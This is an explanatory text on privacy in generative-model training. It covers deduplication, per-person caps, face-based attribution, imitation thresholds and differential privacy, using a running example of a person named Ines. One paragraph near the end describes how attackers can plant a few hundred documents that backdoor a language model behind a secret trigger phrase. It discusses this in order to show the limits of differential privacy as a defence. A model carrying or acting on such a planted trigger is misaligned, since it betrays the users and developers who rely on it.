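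The third row, from Carlini and colleagues, shows a much smaller improvement. They gave the models the beginning of each passage, as in the standard extraction test. Deduplication cut the success rate to a third for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but it didn't help for passages with more than about 100. The researchers suggest that the filter missed slightly different copies of these passages. All three rows describe one training experiment on one dataset, so they can't show how far the result applies to current models.

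Kandpal and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could tell copied passages from the rest of a model's output. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.88 before deduplication and 0.87 after. The deduplicated model leaked far fewer passages, but an attacker could recognize them almost as easily. The researchers suspect the passages that still leak are unusual.

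The Stable Diffusion 3 developers trained two models with the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 design, one on data with exact duplicates removed and the other on data with near-duplicates removed too. They then repeated the 2023 extraction attack with the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of apparently memorized images to about a fifth. Like the original attack, the test covered only heavily duplicated images.

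### Effect on model quality

Deduplication usually does little harm to a model's performance and sometimes improves it, because less of the training repeats text the model has already processed. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication made datasets up to 19 percent smaller, and that models trained on them predicted new text as well as models trained on the original data, or up to 10 percent better. In a much larger comparison, Wang and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models on differently deduplicated versions of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and averaged each model's scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

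| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then suffix array | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated segment | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then a variable number of copies | 905 billion | 52.90 |

MinHash deleted 84 percent of the data and lowered the score by less than half a point. Removing repeated passages as well raised the score above its original level. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. Each model trained on only 295 billion tokens, fewer than any of the datasets contained. A developer who wanted to train on 6 trillion tokens would have to go through the trillion tokens left after deduplication about six times, which would bring back some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

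### Copies with small changes

A filter that looks for exact matches can easily miss copies that have been lightly edited. If an editor changes four evenly spaced words in a 100-token passage, the two versions no longer share a run of 50 tokens, the usual threshold, so the filter keeps both. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether a model still learns from such copies. They fine-tuned a language model on books containing ten copies of an invented passage and measured how well they could tell passages in the training data from similar ones outside it. The score was 0.90 with identical copies, 0.87 when each copy had four changed tokens, and 0.59 with only a single copy.

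In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), the same researchers calculated how many exact copies would produce the same memorization as a set of altered ones. When they changed 10 of the 100 tokens, each altered copy counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy across the models tested. When they changed half the tokens, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. If 29 websites each edited a tenth of Ines's profile, those versions might together add as much memorization as 17 to 19 exact copies.

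Near-copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a dataset whose developers had already removed similar documents, and selected 100 passages that still had about 1,000 exact copies each. On average, each passage had roughly 4,000 further versions within 14 edits. Removing every 50-token match would have left about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. Many passages like these come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages that differ in little more than the name. Few private individuals have text with a thousand copies, so the counts are better evidence of how much the filters miss than of a typical person's risk.

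### Different material about the same person

Completely rewritten versions of a passage counted for only 0.13 to 0.34 as much toward memorization as an exact copy, and the more words a paraphrase shared with the original, the more it counted. Shilov and colleagues conclude that these models mostly memorize wording rather than meaning. Their measure concerns one specific passage, so this doesn't contradict the Hubble experiments, in which paraphrased biographies made a large model better at answering questions about a person.

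Larger models may also treat different wordings of the same content as more alike. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients produced by 1,000 web documents with those produced by their Chinese, French and German translations. In weak models, the gradients mainly reflected the language of the text, but as models became more capable, a document and its translation pushed the weights in increasingly similar directions. The study did not test what the models could later recall, but the result suggests that Ines's profile and a French article about her could reinforce each other in a large model, though a filter that looks for shared wording would not connect them.

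Aubin and colleagues found that pairs of photographs below their threshold were often related but visibly different, such as separate frames from one series, and kept them to make the dataset more diverse. Even hundreds of different photographs of one person would therefore normally stay in the dataset.

### Copies that developers keep or restore

Repetition can also be a sign of quality, since people tend to quote and repost good writing. Wang and colleagues found that even after MinHash, lines that appeared more than once made up almost half of FineWeb-Edu by length. The most frequent lines were mostly menus, licenses and adverts, while those with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. Their method therefore keeps more copies of short, moderately repeated passages. If a passage about Ines appeared 30 times, their settings would keep at least 7 copies if it were 256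 characters long, but could keep only one if it were 512 characters or longer.

Other developers delete the copies but record how many there were. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese web pages, calls its version "rehydration". The program keeps one document from each cluster of copies and gives it a weight that rises with the cluster's size, up to a limit meant to hold back spam. Anyone who trains on the data can use the weights to repeat widely copied documents. A profile that 30 newspapers reprinted would then have more influence on the model than a profile that appeared once, and much of the privacy benefit of deduplication would be lost.

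### What deduplication can promise a person

If many websites carry the same text about Ines, thorough deduplication makes a model less likely to reproduce it. She can rely on this only if the developer searched the whole dataset, caught the edited versions and didn't restore the copies later. She usually has no way to check. Deduplication also leaves one copy by design, and Lee and colleagues warn that it is no substitute for keeping passwords and medical records out of the training data.

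Removing duplicates remains useful alongside stronger methods. Kandpal and colleagues point out that a differential privacy guarantee for single examples limits the effect of each copy separately, so 30 copies can still have a large combined effect. Removing 29 of them brings Ines closer to the protection the guarantee describes.

Some researchers have tried to deduplicate by person rather than by wording. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) describes removing examples with duplicate email addresses, even when the surrounding text differs. This could catch several unrelated pages that list Ines's email address. It would miss her sister's conversations about the knee surgery, which mention Ines but don't include her address, and it could delete useful text because a busy company's contact address appears at the bottom.

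## Capping the number of examples per person

Deduplication leaves every different photograph of a person in the dataset, along with every differently worded text. A cap removes some of these. The developer chooses a contribution bound, k, and keeps at most k examples per person.

### The procedure

The developer first works out whom each example comes from or shows, then counts each person's examples. If a person has more than k examples, the developer chooses k to keep and deletes the rest.

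A cap affects only people who have more examples than it allows. In the Enron emails, a cap of 50 per sender would delete 99 percent of the messages from the person who wrote 5,049 and none from the median sender, who wrote 2. Ines Moreau appears in 17 photographs, so a cap of 100 images per person would leave all of them in the data.

It makes sense to remove duplicates before applying the cap. Suppose a dataset has 400 images of a politician, 80 of which are copies of one official portrait. If the cap is 50, a random sample would include about ten copies of that portrait, and the model might memorize it. If the developer removes duplicates first, the sample will include the portrait at most once.

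The simplest way to decide which examples to keep is to choose them at random. Choosing the images with the best quality scores would probably favor sharp, close-up portraits, which may teach a model a face most effectively. The developer also needs to keep the same selection throughout training, because if the program picked a new 50 for every pass through the data, the model could eventually train on all 400. The choice gets harder when examples concern several people or when the developer also adds noise, as later sections explain.

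Developers split long documents into many examples, so for text, a cap of 50 examples per person could delete most of a book but keep 50 one-line forum posts. A limit on tokens per author would avoid this problem.

### Accounts, captions and faces

The easiest way to attribute examples is by account, because platforms already record who posted what. But a cap per account counts Ines's two accounts separately and misses what other people post about her. Much web data also has no useful account attached.

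For images, a developer could instead search the captions for names. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) did this as a first step in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, a study of how image generators learn faces. On average, only 60 percent of the images whose captions named a person showed that person. For example, some images whose captions mentioned Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, did not show her.

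Searching captions for a person's name also misses many images of that person. The researchers took 100,000 random images from LAION-2B, the English-language dataset behind early versions of Stable Diffusion, and used face recognition to look for ten celebrities. They found 52 images of Abraham Lincoln, only one of which had a caption that named him. Across all ten celebrities, the captions named the person in only 6 of 120 cases. The researchers considered the caption search acceptable because the 51 missed images of Lincoln were just 0.051 percent of the sample, but a cap depends on the share of a person's own images that the search finds.

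The true share may be less extreme. Elsewhere, the study estimates that the dataset contains 362,388 images that show Donald Trump and name him in the caption, so a sample of this size should include about 16. The check found none, so it may have missed some captions.

Different people can also share a name. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Michael Jordan, the name of both the basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. A cap based on names would count both men's examples toward a single limit.

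Face recognition avoids the problems with names. The program treats two faces as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. In the carefully checked photographs that Verma and colleagues used for calibration, the lowest similarity between two faces of the same person was 0.56, and the highest between faces of different people was 0.36. They set the cutoff halfway between, at 0.46, which produced no mistakes on those photographs.

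Matching faces across a whole web dataset would be much harder. If the program wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, comparing a face with 100 million others would produce about 100 false matches. Attaching names to faces also requires reference photographs. The researchers' program took the first hundred Google results for each name and selected a group of faces that resembled one another. For Miguel Bezos, every face it selected belonged to Jeff Bezos, and the researchers had to find the right pictures by hand. They could do this for several hundred public figures, but a developer couldn't do it for millions of private individuals. The developer could group similar faces without naming them, though false matches would still put strangers in the same group.

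Face recognition may also work less well for some groups. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate how closely generated pictures of 100 celebrities resembled the real person, then compared the ratings with similarity scores from a face recognition model. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities, and it was higher for men than for women. The groups were small and the pictures were generated, so this is only indirect evidence about matching real photographs. But if a program often fails to match photographs of the same person, more than k images of that person could end up in the data.

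### Biometric law

A developer has to analyze everyone's face to find out who exceeds a face-based cap. The program would have to compute an embedding for each of Ines's 17 photographs, even though the cap would remove none of them.

The law often treats such embeddings as more sensitive than the photographs. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a photograph becomes biometric data when someone processes it with technical means that can uniquely identify a person. The regulation prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. In the United States, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to give people written notice and obtain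 a written release before collecting scans of their face geometry.

A developer using face recognition to protect people would still have to comply with these rules. Asking everyone in a scraped dataset for consent is impractical. Deleting the embeddings after the count would shorten the processing but would not make it lawful.

### How many images a likeness takes

To choose k for images, a developer needs to know roughly how many photographs a model must train on before it can depict someone. Verma and colleagues call this number the imitation threshold. The most direct way to find it would be to train many versions of a model, varying only the number of photographs of one person. The researchers estimated that doing this for counts up to 100,000 would cost about $10 million, so they instead compared different people within existing models.

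The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, whose image counts ranged from zero to hundreds of thousands. For each person, they found training images with the name in the caption, discarded those in which face recognition didn't find the person, and counted the rest. About a quarter of the image links no longer worked. If the researchers didn't adjust for this, a count of 399 would correspond to about 540 images in the original dataset.

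Next, they had each model generate 1,000 pictures of each person, using five prompts that asked for a close-up or portrait. The imitation score was the average similarity between the generated faces and the ten training photographs that most resembled them. They used only ten because a model may learn just one version of a person's appearance. Samuel L. Jackson's age, hair and beard varied in the real photographs, for example, but the generated pictures all showed him as middle-aged and bald, with little or no beard.

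Finally, the researchers sorted the people by image count and used the PELT algorithm to find where the average imitation score changed sharply. They took the first such change as the threshold. In Stable Diffusion 1.1, scores were close to 0 for celebrities with few images and reached about 0.5 for those with the most.

An earlier version of *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) reported lower thresholds. The final version added an older latent diffusion model and averaged the results of 1,000 runs, each on a random subset of the people.

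| Model | Image-caption pairs in dataset | Celebrities, 2024 | Celebrities, final | Politicians, 2024 | Politicians, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | – | 626 | – | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 399 | 234 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 371 | 234 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 527 | 617 | 369 | 385 |

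The researchers also estimated thresholds for artists' styles, and their estimates across both subjects range from 200 to 700 images. These figures are imprecise. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the final paper gives a margin of 85 images either way for celebrities and 87 for politicians. It also gives margins of about 3 images, but these seem to describe the precision of the average rather than the variation between runs.

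Politicians had lower thresholds in every model. Verma and colleagues suggest this is because politicians had about twice as many photographs of themselves alone, which makes it easier for a model to connect the name with the face. The thresholds didn't rise steadily with dataset size, and the model with the smallest dataset had the highest thresholds, so a developer couldn't simply set the cap as a fixed share of the data.

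### How far to trust the threshold

The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that people within a group are interchangeable, so that a celebrity with 300 images shows what would happen to any other celebrity with 300. To test this, the researchers compared people whose image counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference in imitation score was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. This is weak support because positive and negative differences cancel out, so the average could be small even if people with similar counts had very different scores.

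The second assumption is that nothing else explains the link between image count and likeness. Famous people differ from obscure ones in many ways, so the researchers tested this assumption by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on images of ten politicians who had become prominent after the release of its training data. For each politician, they mixed 50 to 800 photographs with random web images to make a set of 10,000, then trained the model on the set once.

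| Photographs of the politician | Average imitation score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.21 |
| 250 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.29 |
| 800 | 0.34 |

In the original model, politicians above the threshold had an average score of 0.26. The fine-tuned model reached that score at 250 photographs, which the researchers took as confirmation of their earlier estimate of 234 for the same model. The experiment shows that adding photographs causes a likeness to improve, but the score rose gradually, with no jump at 250. The conditions were also very different from pretraining. The 250 photographs made up 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning data but would be about one in nine million images in LAION-2B.

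The third assumption is that every image of a person contributes equally. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned the model 20 times on different random sets of 400 photographs of the same politician and got nearly the same score each time. But random sets that large will usually contain a similar mix of good and bad pictures, so the test can't show whether the model learns more from a clear portrait than from a crowded group photograph. In the 2024 version, they observed that people photographed mostly alone and close up had higher imitation scores.

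In a separate check of the threshold, 15 participants who did not know the study's purpose rated how closely generated images of 40 celebrities resembled the real people. Half of the celebrities had image counts above the threshold and half had counts below it. The threshold matched the participants' judgments of whether the model had produced a likeness for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5 percent). It is a useful guide for the group as a whole, but it would have been wrong about the other seven.

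### Aliases and group photographs

The actor Thandiwe Newton had 172 images in the training data, well below the threshold, but her imitation score was 0.26. Celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Captions more often spelled her name "Thandie", and the researchers found another 12,177 images under that spelling. The model's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, represented the two spellings almost identically, so the model could use what it had learned from one name when given the other.

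A cap based on exact names would fail in the same way. With k set at 200, the developer would keep all 172 images under the first spelling and 200 under the second, or 372 in total. For someone known by a birth name, a married name and a nickname, the developer could keep up to k images under each. The study's own list contains misspellings, including "Christiano Ronaldo" for the footballer, with 980 images, and "Jimmy Buffet" for the singer, with 360. These counts probably leave out most captions that spell the names correctly.

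Verma and colleagues say that everyone below the threshold with a worryingly high score had many more images than estimated, mainly because of aliases. This supports the idea that a likeness requires many images. It also means a developer who can't resolve aliases can't be sure who is below the threshold.

Some people appeared in many images, but the model still produced poor likenesses of them. Cacee Cobb was alone in only 6 of her 706 images, and Sofia Hellqvist was alone in 67 of her 1,296. The researchers think that a model has trouble learning which face belongs to a name when several people are in the picture. Group photographs explained only about 20 percent of these cases, and the researchers found no common cause for the rest.

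Cobb's case shows why the choice of images matters as much as their number. If a developer capped her at 100 images and chose the clearest portraits, the set would include all 6 pictures of her alone, while a random choice would include about one of them. The random set would probably teach the model less about her face, although the study did not test this.

### Newer image generators

The models in the threshold study are all from 2022, so its estimates may not apply to current ones. Alper and colleagues tested newer models, including Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1, with the names of 1,269 people who have Wikipedia pages. They generated four pictures for each name and compared them with a real photograph of the person. The models generally produced better likenesses of more famous people, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model.

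The study measured fame by views of a person's Wikipedia page, so it doesn't estimate how many images a newer model needs. The researchers note that developers of leading image generators do not fully disclose their training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to count the images. Page views are also a rough substitute for image counts, especially because the researchers used views from a single day in January 2026.

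They also built a test that doesn't need a photograph of the person. If a model has learned someone's face, several pictures generated from the name tend to show the same person; otherwise, each picture shows a different face. The researchers altered each real name slightly, changing "Jodie Foster" to "Jolie Fuster", and checked whether they could tell the real name from the altered one using the generated pictures. For the more famous half of the names, the test was right about 90 percent of the time with the base version of Stable Diffusion XL. For the least famous tenth, it did little better than chance with any of the models. These results fit the idea that people with little training data are harder to imitate, but they don't show how much data a model needs to imitate someone.

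Stable Diffusion XL produced a recognizable likeness of the actor Casey Wilson, while the FLUX models gave her a generic face. Alper and colleagues mention speculation in online forums that FLUX's developer rewrote captions or removed people's names from them. If so, FLUX's weaker likenesses may have little to do with how many photographs of each person were in the data.

### Whether a low cap would prevent a likeness

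A cap well below the threshold would probably make likenesses of famous people worse. Few people with low counts had high imitation scores, and the fine-tuning experiment shows that reducing the number of photographs weakens a likeness. But Verma and colleagues didn't train a model on capped data, so this prediction is untested.

The threshold is a poor choice for k because it describes a group of people, and the researchers say their method can't estimate it for one individual. Someone with a distinctive face and many clear portraits may need fewer images than average. In the fine-tuning experiment, 100 photographs already produced more than half of the researchers' benchmark score. The 2024 paper recommends erring toward a lower estimate because wrongly assuming that the model can't depict someone is the worse mistake for privacy. A cautious developer might choose 50 instead of 250, but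 no experiment establishes that 50 is safe in pretraining.

The text encoder could also weaken the protection. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 use different encoders, and the researchers think this explains much of the difference between the two models' thresholds. These encoders learn from large collections of captioned images before the image generator's training begins. If an encoder associates a name with a particular appearance, capping only the generator's data may leave some of that information in place, so the developer would need to cap the encoder's data as well.

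Even if a cap kept a model from learning a person's likeness, the model could still memorize a single unusual picture. A cap in pretraining also can't stop someone from fine-tuning the released model on new photographs of a person.

There is no comparable threshold for text. In the Hubble experiments, 16 copies of a biography were enough for recall, and a cap of 50 examples per person could leave all 16 in place.

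### Caps in practice

Researchers limit the number of examples per user when they train language models with differential privacy. Developers of commercial image generators disclose little about their training data, so it is unclear whether any of them limits the number of images per person.

Public Domain 12M is unusually well documented, but Meyer and colleagues don't mention limiting the number of images of any one person. They describe filtering 38 million images for size, content and quality, and removing duplicates. They also replaced the original captions with computer-generated ones, partly because the originals might contain personal details that a model could memorize. They deleted the names of artists who were still living after 1954 from the new captions so that a model wouldn't associate those names with similar-looking older work.

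Removing names requires no face recognition and could make it harder to request someone's likeness by name. But the photographs remain in the data, so the model can still learn from the face or memorize a particular picture. Meyer and colleagues also let the public flag images over privacy concerns. A flagged image is hidden immediately, and if reviewers uphold the complaint, they replace the image with a similar one. This works only if someone finds and reports the image, and it can't change models already trained on it.

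Some developers block likenesses when people use the model. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E refused many requests to recreate a set of pictures that included recognizable celebrities, so the study used Stable Diffusion 3, which generated them. A refusal doesn't show how many photographs of a celebrity the model trained on, or whether it could draw the face without the block.

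## Differential privacy and the choice of what it protects

A cap limits how many of a person's examples a model trains on, while differential privacy limits how much those examples can change the trained model. Researchers defined differential privacy in 2006 for analyses of sensitive databases. It also applies to generative models, where training is the analysis and the trained model is the result.

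### The definition

Training is partly random. The program typically starts from random weights and processes examples in a random order, and under differential privacy it also adds noise, so one dataset can lead to many different models. The definition compares the models that two almost identical datasets are likely to produce. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

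Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that training on D produces a model in S. D and D′ might be the training data with and without one of Ines Moreau's forum posts. S can be any group of models, such as all those that correctly complete "Ines Moreau's locker code is". The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when epsilon is 1 and 7.4 when it is 2. Delta is a small extra allowance. The rule also holds with the two datasets swapped, so it limits decreases in probability as well as increases.

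Suppose one of Ines's posts contains a three-digit locker code. A model trained without that post has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the code. With epsilon at 1, training on the post can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus delta. With epsilon at 5, the limit is about 148 in 1,000. With epsilon at 10, the formula gives a probability above 1, so it sets no limit.

A random ten-digit number is much better protected. If it appears only in that post, a model trained without the post has a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing it. Even with epsilon at 10, training on the post can raise that chance to at most about 2 in a million, plus delta. A weak guarantee can therefore protect a long random number while doing little for a fact that outsiders could easily guess.

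### Epsilon as a limit on belief

Epsilon also limits how confident an observer can become that a person's data was used. Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates this with a survey about illegal drugs. Each participant secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on heads. On tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Drug users therefore say "yes" 75 percent of the time and everyone else does so 25 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1. An interviewer who initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a participant uses drugs will be 75 percent sure of it after a "yes" and 25 percent sure after a "no".

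For a trained model, the observer's odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring δ. If the observer starts with a belief of 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 1 (73 percent) when ε is 1 and 7.4 to 1 (88 percent) when ε is 2. The table gives the highest possible belief for other starting points.

| Epsilon | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
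|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.96% | 99.995% |

These limits hold even for an observer who already knows every other item in the dataset. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) derives what the definition guarantees against observers with any outside knowledge, including when delta is above zero. In that case, an observer can learn more than the table allows, but only with a small probability that depends on delta.

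Experts give only rough advice about which values are acceptable. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, consider an epsilon below 1 strong and one below 10 reasonable. Near and Darais (2023), in the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also consider values up to 1 strong. They add that many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and that experiments at the higher end did not always find meaningful privacy. At 10, the guarantee barely limits how confidently a worst-case observer could answer a yes-or-no question. A developer who calls that reasonable is relying mostly on real attackers knowing far less than that observer, and should test that assumption.

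### What delta allows

Delta is often explained as the probability that something goes wrong. *The privacy loss random variable* calls this a shortcut that is sometimes inaccurate, but the explanation does show why delta has to be tiny. A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes their whole record exposes each person with probability 1/n, so it satisfies the definition with delta just above 1/n, however small epsilon is. With a million people and a delta of one in 100,000, the definition alone would permit publishing several people's whole records.

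Ponomareva and colleagues therefore mention setting delta at 1/n^1.1, where n is the number of privacy units. For a million users, this is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A developer who protects whole users must set n to the number of users, even if the dataset contains a thousand times as many examples.

Methods that add bell-curve noise, including DP-SGD, usually don't fail suddenly in this way. One amount of noise corresponds to many pairs of epsilon and delta. Near and Darais give an example in which the same guarantee has an epsilon of 1.45 when delta is 10⁻², or 4.39 when delta is 10⁻²⁰. A developer can report a smaller epsilon by choosing a larger delta, so two epsilons are comparable only when their deltas are equal.

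### Which datasets count as neighbors

The formula provides no guarantee until the developer decides which datasets are neighbors. The developer must choose the privacy unit and what change to one unit is allowed, such as adding, removing or replacing it.

| Privacy unit | Neighboring datasets differ in | Largest difference for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Example | One example | 1 of her 452 examples |
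| User | Everything from one account | Her 300 forum posts |
| Person | Everything from or about one human being | All 452 examples |

The second part matters less but can change epsilon by a factor of two. Some guarantees compare datasets with and without a unit. Others compare datasets in which one unit has been replaced with another. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses replacement. According to NIST's glossary entry for *bounded differential privacy*, this version allows a developer to publish the exact size of the dataset. Replacing a unit means removing one and adding another, so a guarantee with epsilon 1 for removal and addition may weaken to epsilon 2 for replacement.

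Near and Darais argue that the privacy unit often matters more for real-world privacy than epsilon does. They imagine a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. The stand publishes the total with differential privacy, and an observer who knows everyone else's purchases wants to know whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Under what NIST calls *event-level privacy*, neighboring datasets differ in a single event, such as one sale. The two possibilities differ by at least 172 sales, so the guarantee doesn't stop the observer from telling them apart. If the unit is the customer, any two versions of that customer's purchase history are neighbors, and the guarantee applies.

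Example-level privacy is the equivalent for generative models. Chua and colleagues point out that most evaluations of language models use each text record as the privacy unit, which implicitly assumes that every user contributes only one record. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a banking assistant whose customers mention the same account number in several conversations. Protecting each conversation separately may not stop a model from memorizing the number.

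Some developers choose a unit between the example and the user, such as everything one account posted in a day. This protects a single event but not a habit. A daily unit could hide that Ines went running on a particular Tuesday, but not that she runs every Tuesday. Near and Darais call user-level privacy the safest default. Near, Darais and colleagues published the final version of the guidelines in March 2025.

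Protecting each user still doesn't guarantee the same protection to each person. Ponomareva and colleagues write that person-level privacy would need a dataset in which every example carried a stable identifier for each real person associated with it, and that such datasets essentially never exist. Developers can usually offer protection for each user ID instead. Someone with two accounts gets a weaker guarantee than the advertised one, and developers can use group privacy to calculate how much weaker.

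### Group privacy

Suppose a developer guarantees (ε, δ) for each example and a person has k of them. Removing that person's examples one at a time gives a chain of datasets, each a neighbor of the next. Let P₀ be the probability that training on the full dataset produces a model in S, P₁ the probability after removing one example, and so on. Applying the definition to the first two links gives

P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · P₂ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · P₂ + δ(1 + e^ε)

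and after k links

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) · Pₖ + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Each term in the last bracket is e^ε times the one before it, so the terms add up to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The person's guarantee is therefore

(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1))

Vadhan (2017) gives this argument in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, and *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021) states the result in the same form. The table applies the result to an example-level guarantee with epsilon 1 and delta 10⁻⁸, which looks strong.

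| Examples per person | Epsilon | Delta | Highest belief from 50%, ignoring delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.995% |
| 19 | 19 | Above 1 | No limit |

Epsilon grows steadily, but each further example multiplies delta by about 2.7. At 19 examples delta passes 1, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. In the Enron emails, the median sender, with 2 messages, would keep a useful guarantee, while the sender with 5,049 would have none. Ines's 300 forum posts are also far past the limit, so the guarantee can't rule out that a model has memorized them, though it may not have. This formula works for any differentially private procedure, and researchers can calculate tighter bounds for DP-SGD.

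The length of an example also affects how well each author is protected. If a developer cuts every document in half to fit a shorter training sequence, each author has twice as many examples, and the author's epsilon doubles even though the published epsilon stays the same.

Example-level privacy also offers little protection against imitation. Verma and colleagues estimated that image generators need a few hundred different photographs to learn someone's face. A generator could satisfy a strong guarantee for each of 400 photographs of a politician and still learn to draw the politician from all of them together.

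Without a cap on examples per user, k has no upper limit, so under group privacy an example-level guarantee gives users no definite protection. If the developer allows at most 10 examples per user and trains with an example-level epsilon of 0.1, every user gets an epsilon of at most 1. The cap has to apply to the whole dataset, because one that resets every month lets k keep growing. This protection requires more noise. In the basic method of adding bell-curve noise, the amount needed is inversely proportional to epsilon, so lowering the example-level epsilon from 1 to 0.1 takes about ten times as much.

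The same bound limits attackers who plant content in a model's training data. An attacker might publish documents that teach a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. If S is the set of models with that flaw, and such a model would otherwise arise once in a million training runs, then with epsilon at 1, one planted document can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a million, plus delta. But one person can publish hundreds of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An example-level guarantee with epsilon at 1 gives no useful limit for 250 documents. A user-level guarantee would cover them all if they came from one account, so to get around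 it the attacker would have to spread them over many accounts or websites.

### Using the same data again

When a developer trains several models on the same person's data, the privacy losses add up, a property called composition. If two training runs use independent noise and each can shift the odds by a factor of e^ε, together they can shift them by e^ε · e^ε, or e^(2ε). A developer who trains a new model every year on Ines's posts, each time with epsilon 1 and delta 10⁻⁸, reaches epsilon 10 and delta 10⁻⁷ after ten years. This is why Near and Darais describe epsilon as a budget. The developer sets a total in advance, and every use of the data uses up part of it.

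If each training run has epsilon 1, using one example in ten runs and using ten examples in one run both give epsilon 10. But delta is over a thousand times larger in the second case, because group privacy multiplies it with each additional example, while composition only adds up the deltas of the runs.

Adding up the epsilons overstates the total privacy loss when there are many small uses of the data. Some results make it look more likely that a person's data was present and others less likely, so they partly cancel. A formula that accounts for this gives a total epsilon of about 6.3 instead of 10 for 100 uses with epsilon 0.1 each, but adds 10⁻⁶ to delta. DP-SGD depends on tighter bounds of this kind because one training run may use the same data in thousands of updates.

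Privacy budgets don't sum across training runs that protect separate units. If a developer trains one model on forum accounts and another on chatbot accounts, each with an epsilon of 1, every account still has an epsilon of 1. But a person with an account in both datasets has a combined epsilon of 2. The developer can't see this in the privacy accounting without knowing that the two accounts belong to the same person.

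The privacy budget covers only training that uses differential privacy. If the developer also releases a model trained without it on the same posts, that model can leak them despite the guarantee for the other models. A guarantee about a model also doesn't help if someone steals the raw data.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy compares a model with the one the developer would have got without a particular unit of data. It doesn't hide anything that a model trained without that unit would also have learned. Dwork (2011) illustrates this with a smoker named Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen whether or not she took part, so the harm came from the finding rather than her participation. Similarly, a language model might learn from thousands of other runners that people who train as Ines does often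 have knee trouble, and someone who knows her routine could then guess that she has it too.

User-level privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one person, so a model with a strong guarantee can't reliably learn a fact that appears in only one user's data, even if the fact is harmless and useful. Vadhan notes that differential privacy is unsuitable when the aim is to single out a particular individual in the data. It would also be unsuitable for training a shared model to remember each customer's preferences.

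A model trained with differential privacy can also learn facts about a specific person if enough other people write about that person. It can learn a prime minister's name, career and illnesses from thousands of authors, and removing any one author's text would change almost nothing. The guarantee still holds for every author, even though the model has learned these facts about the prime minister.

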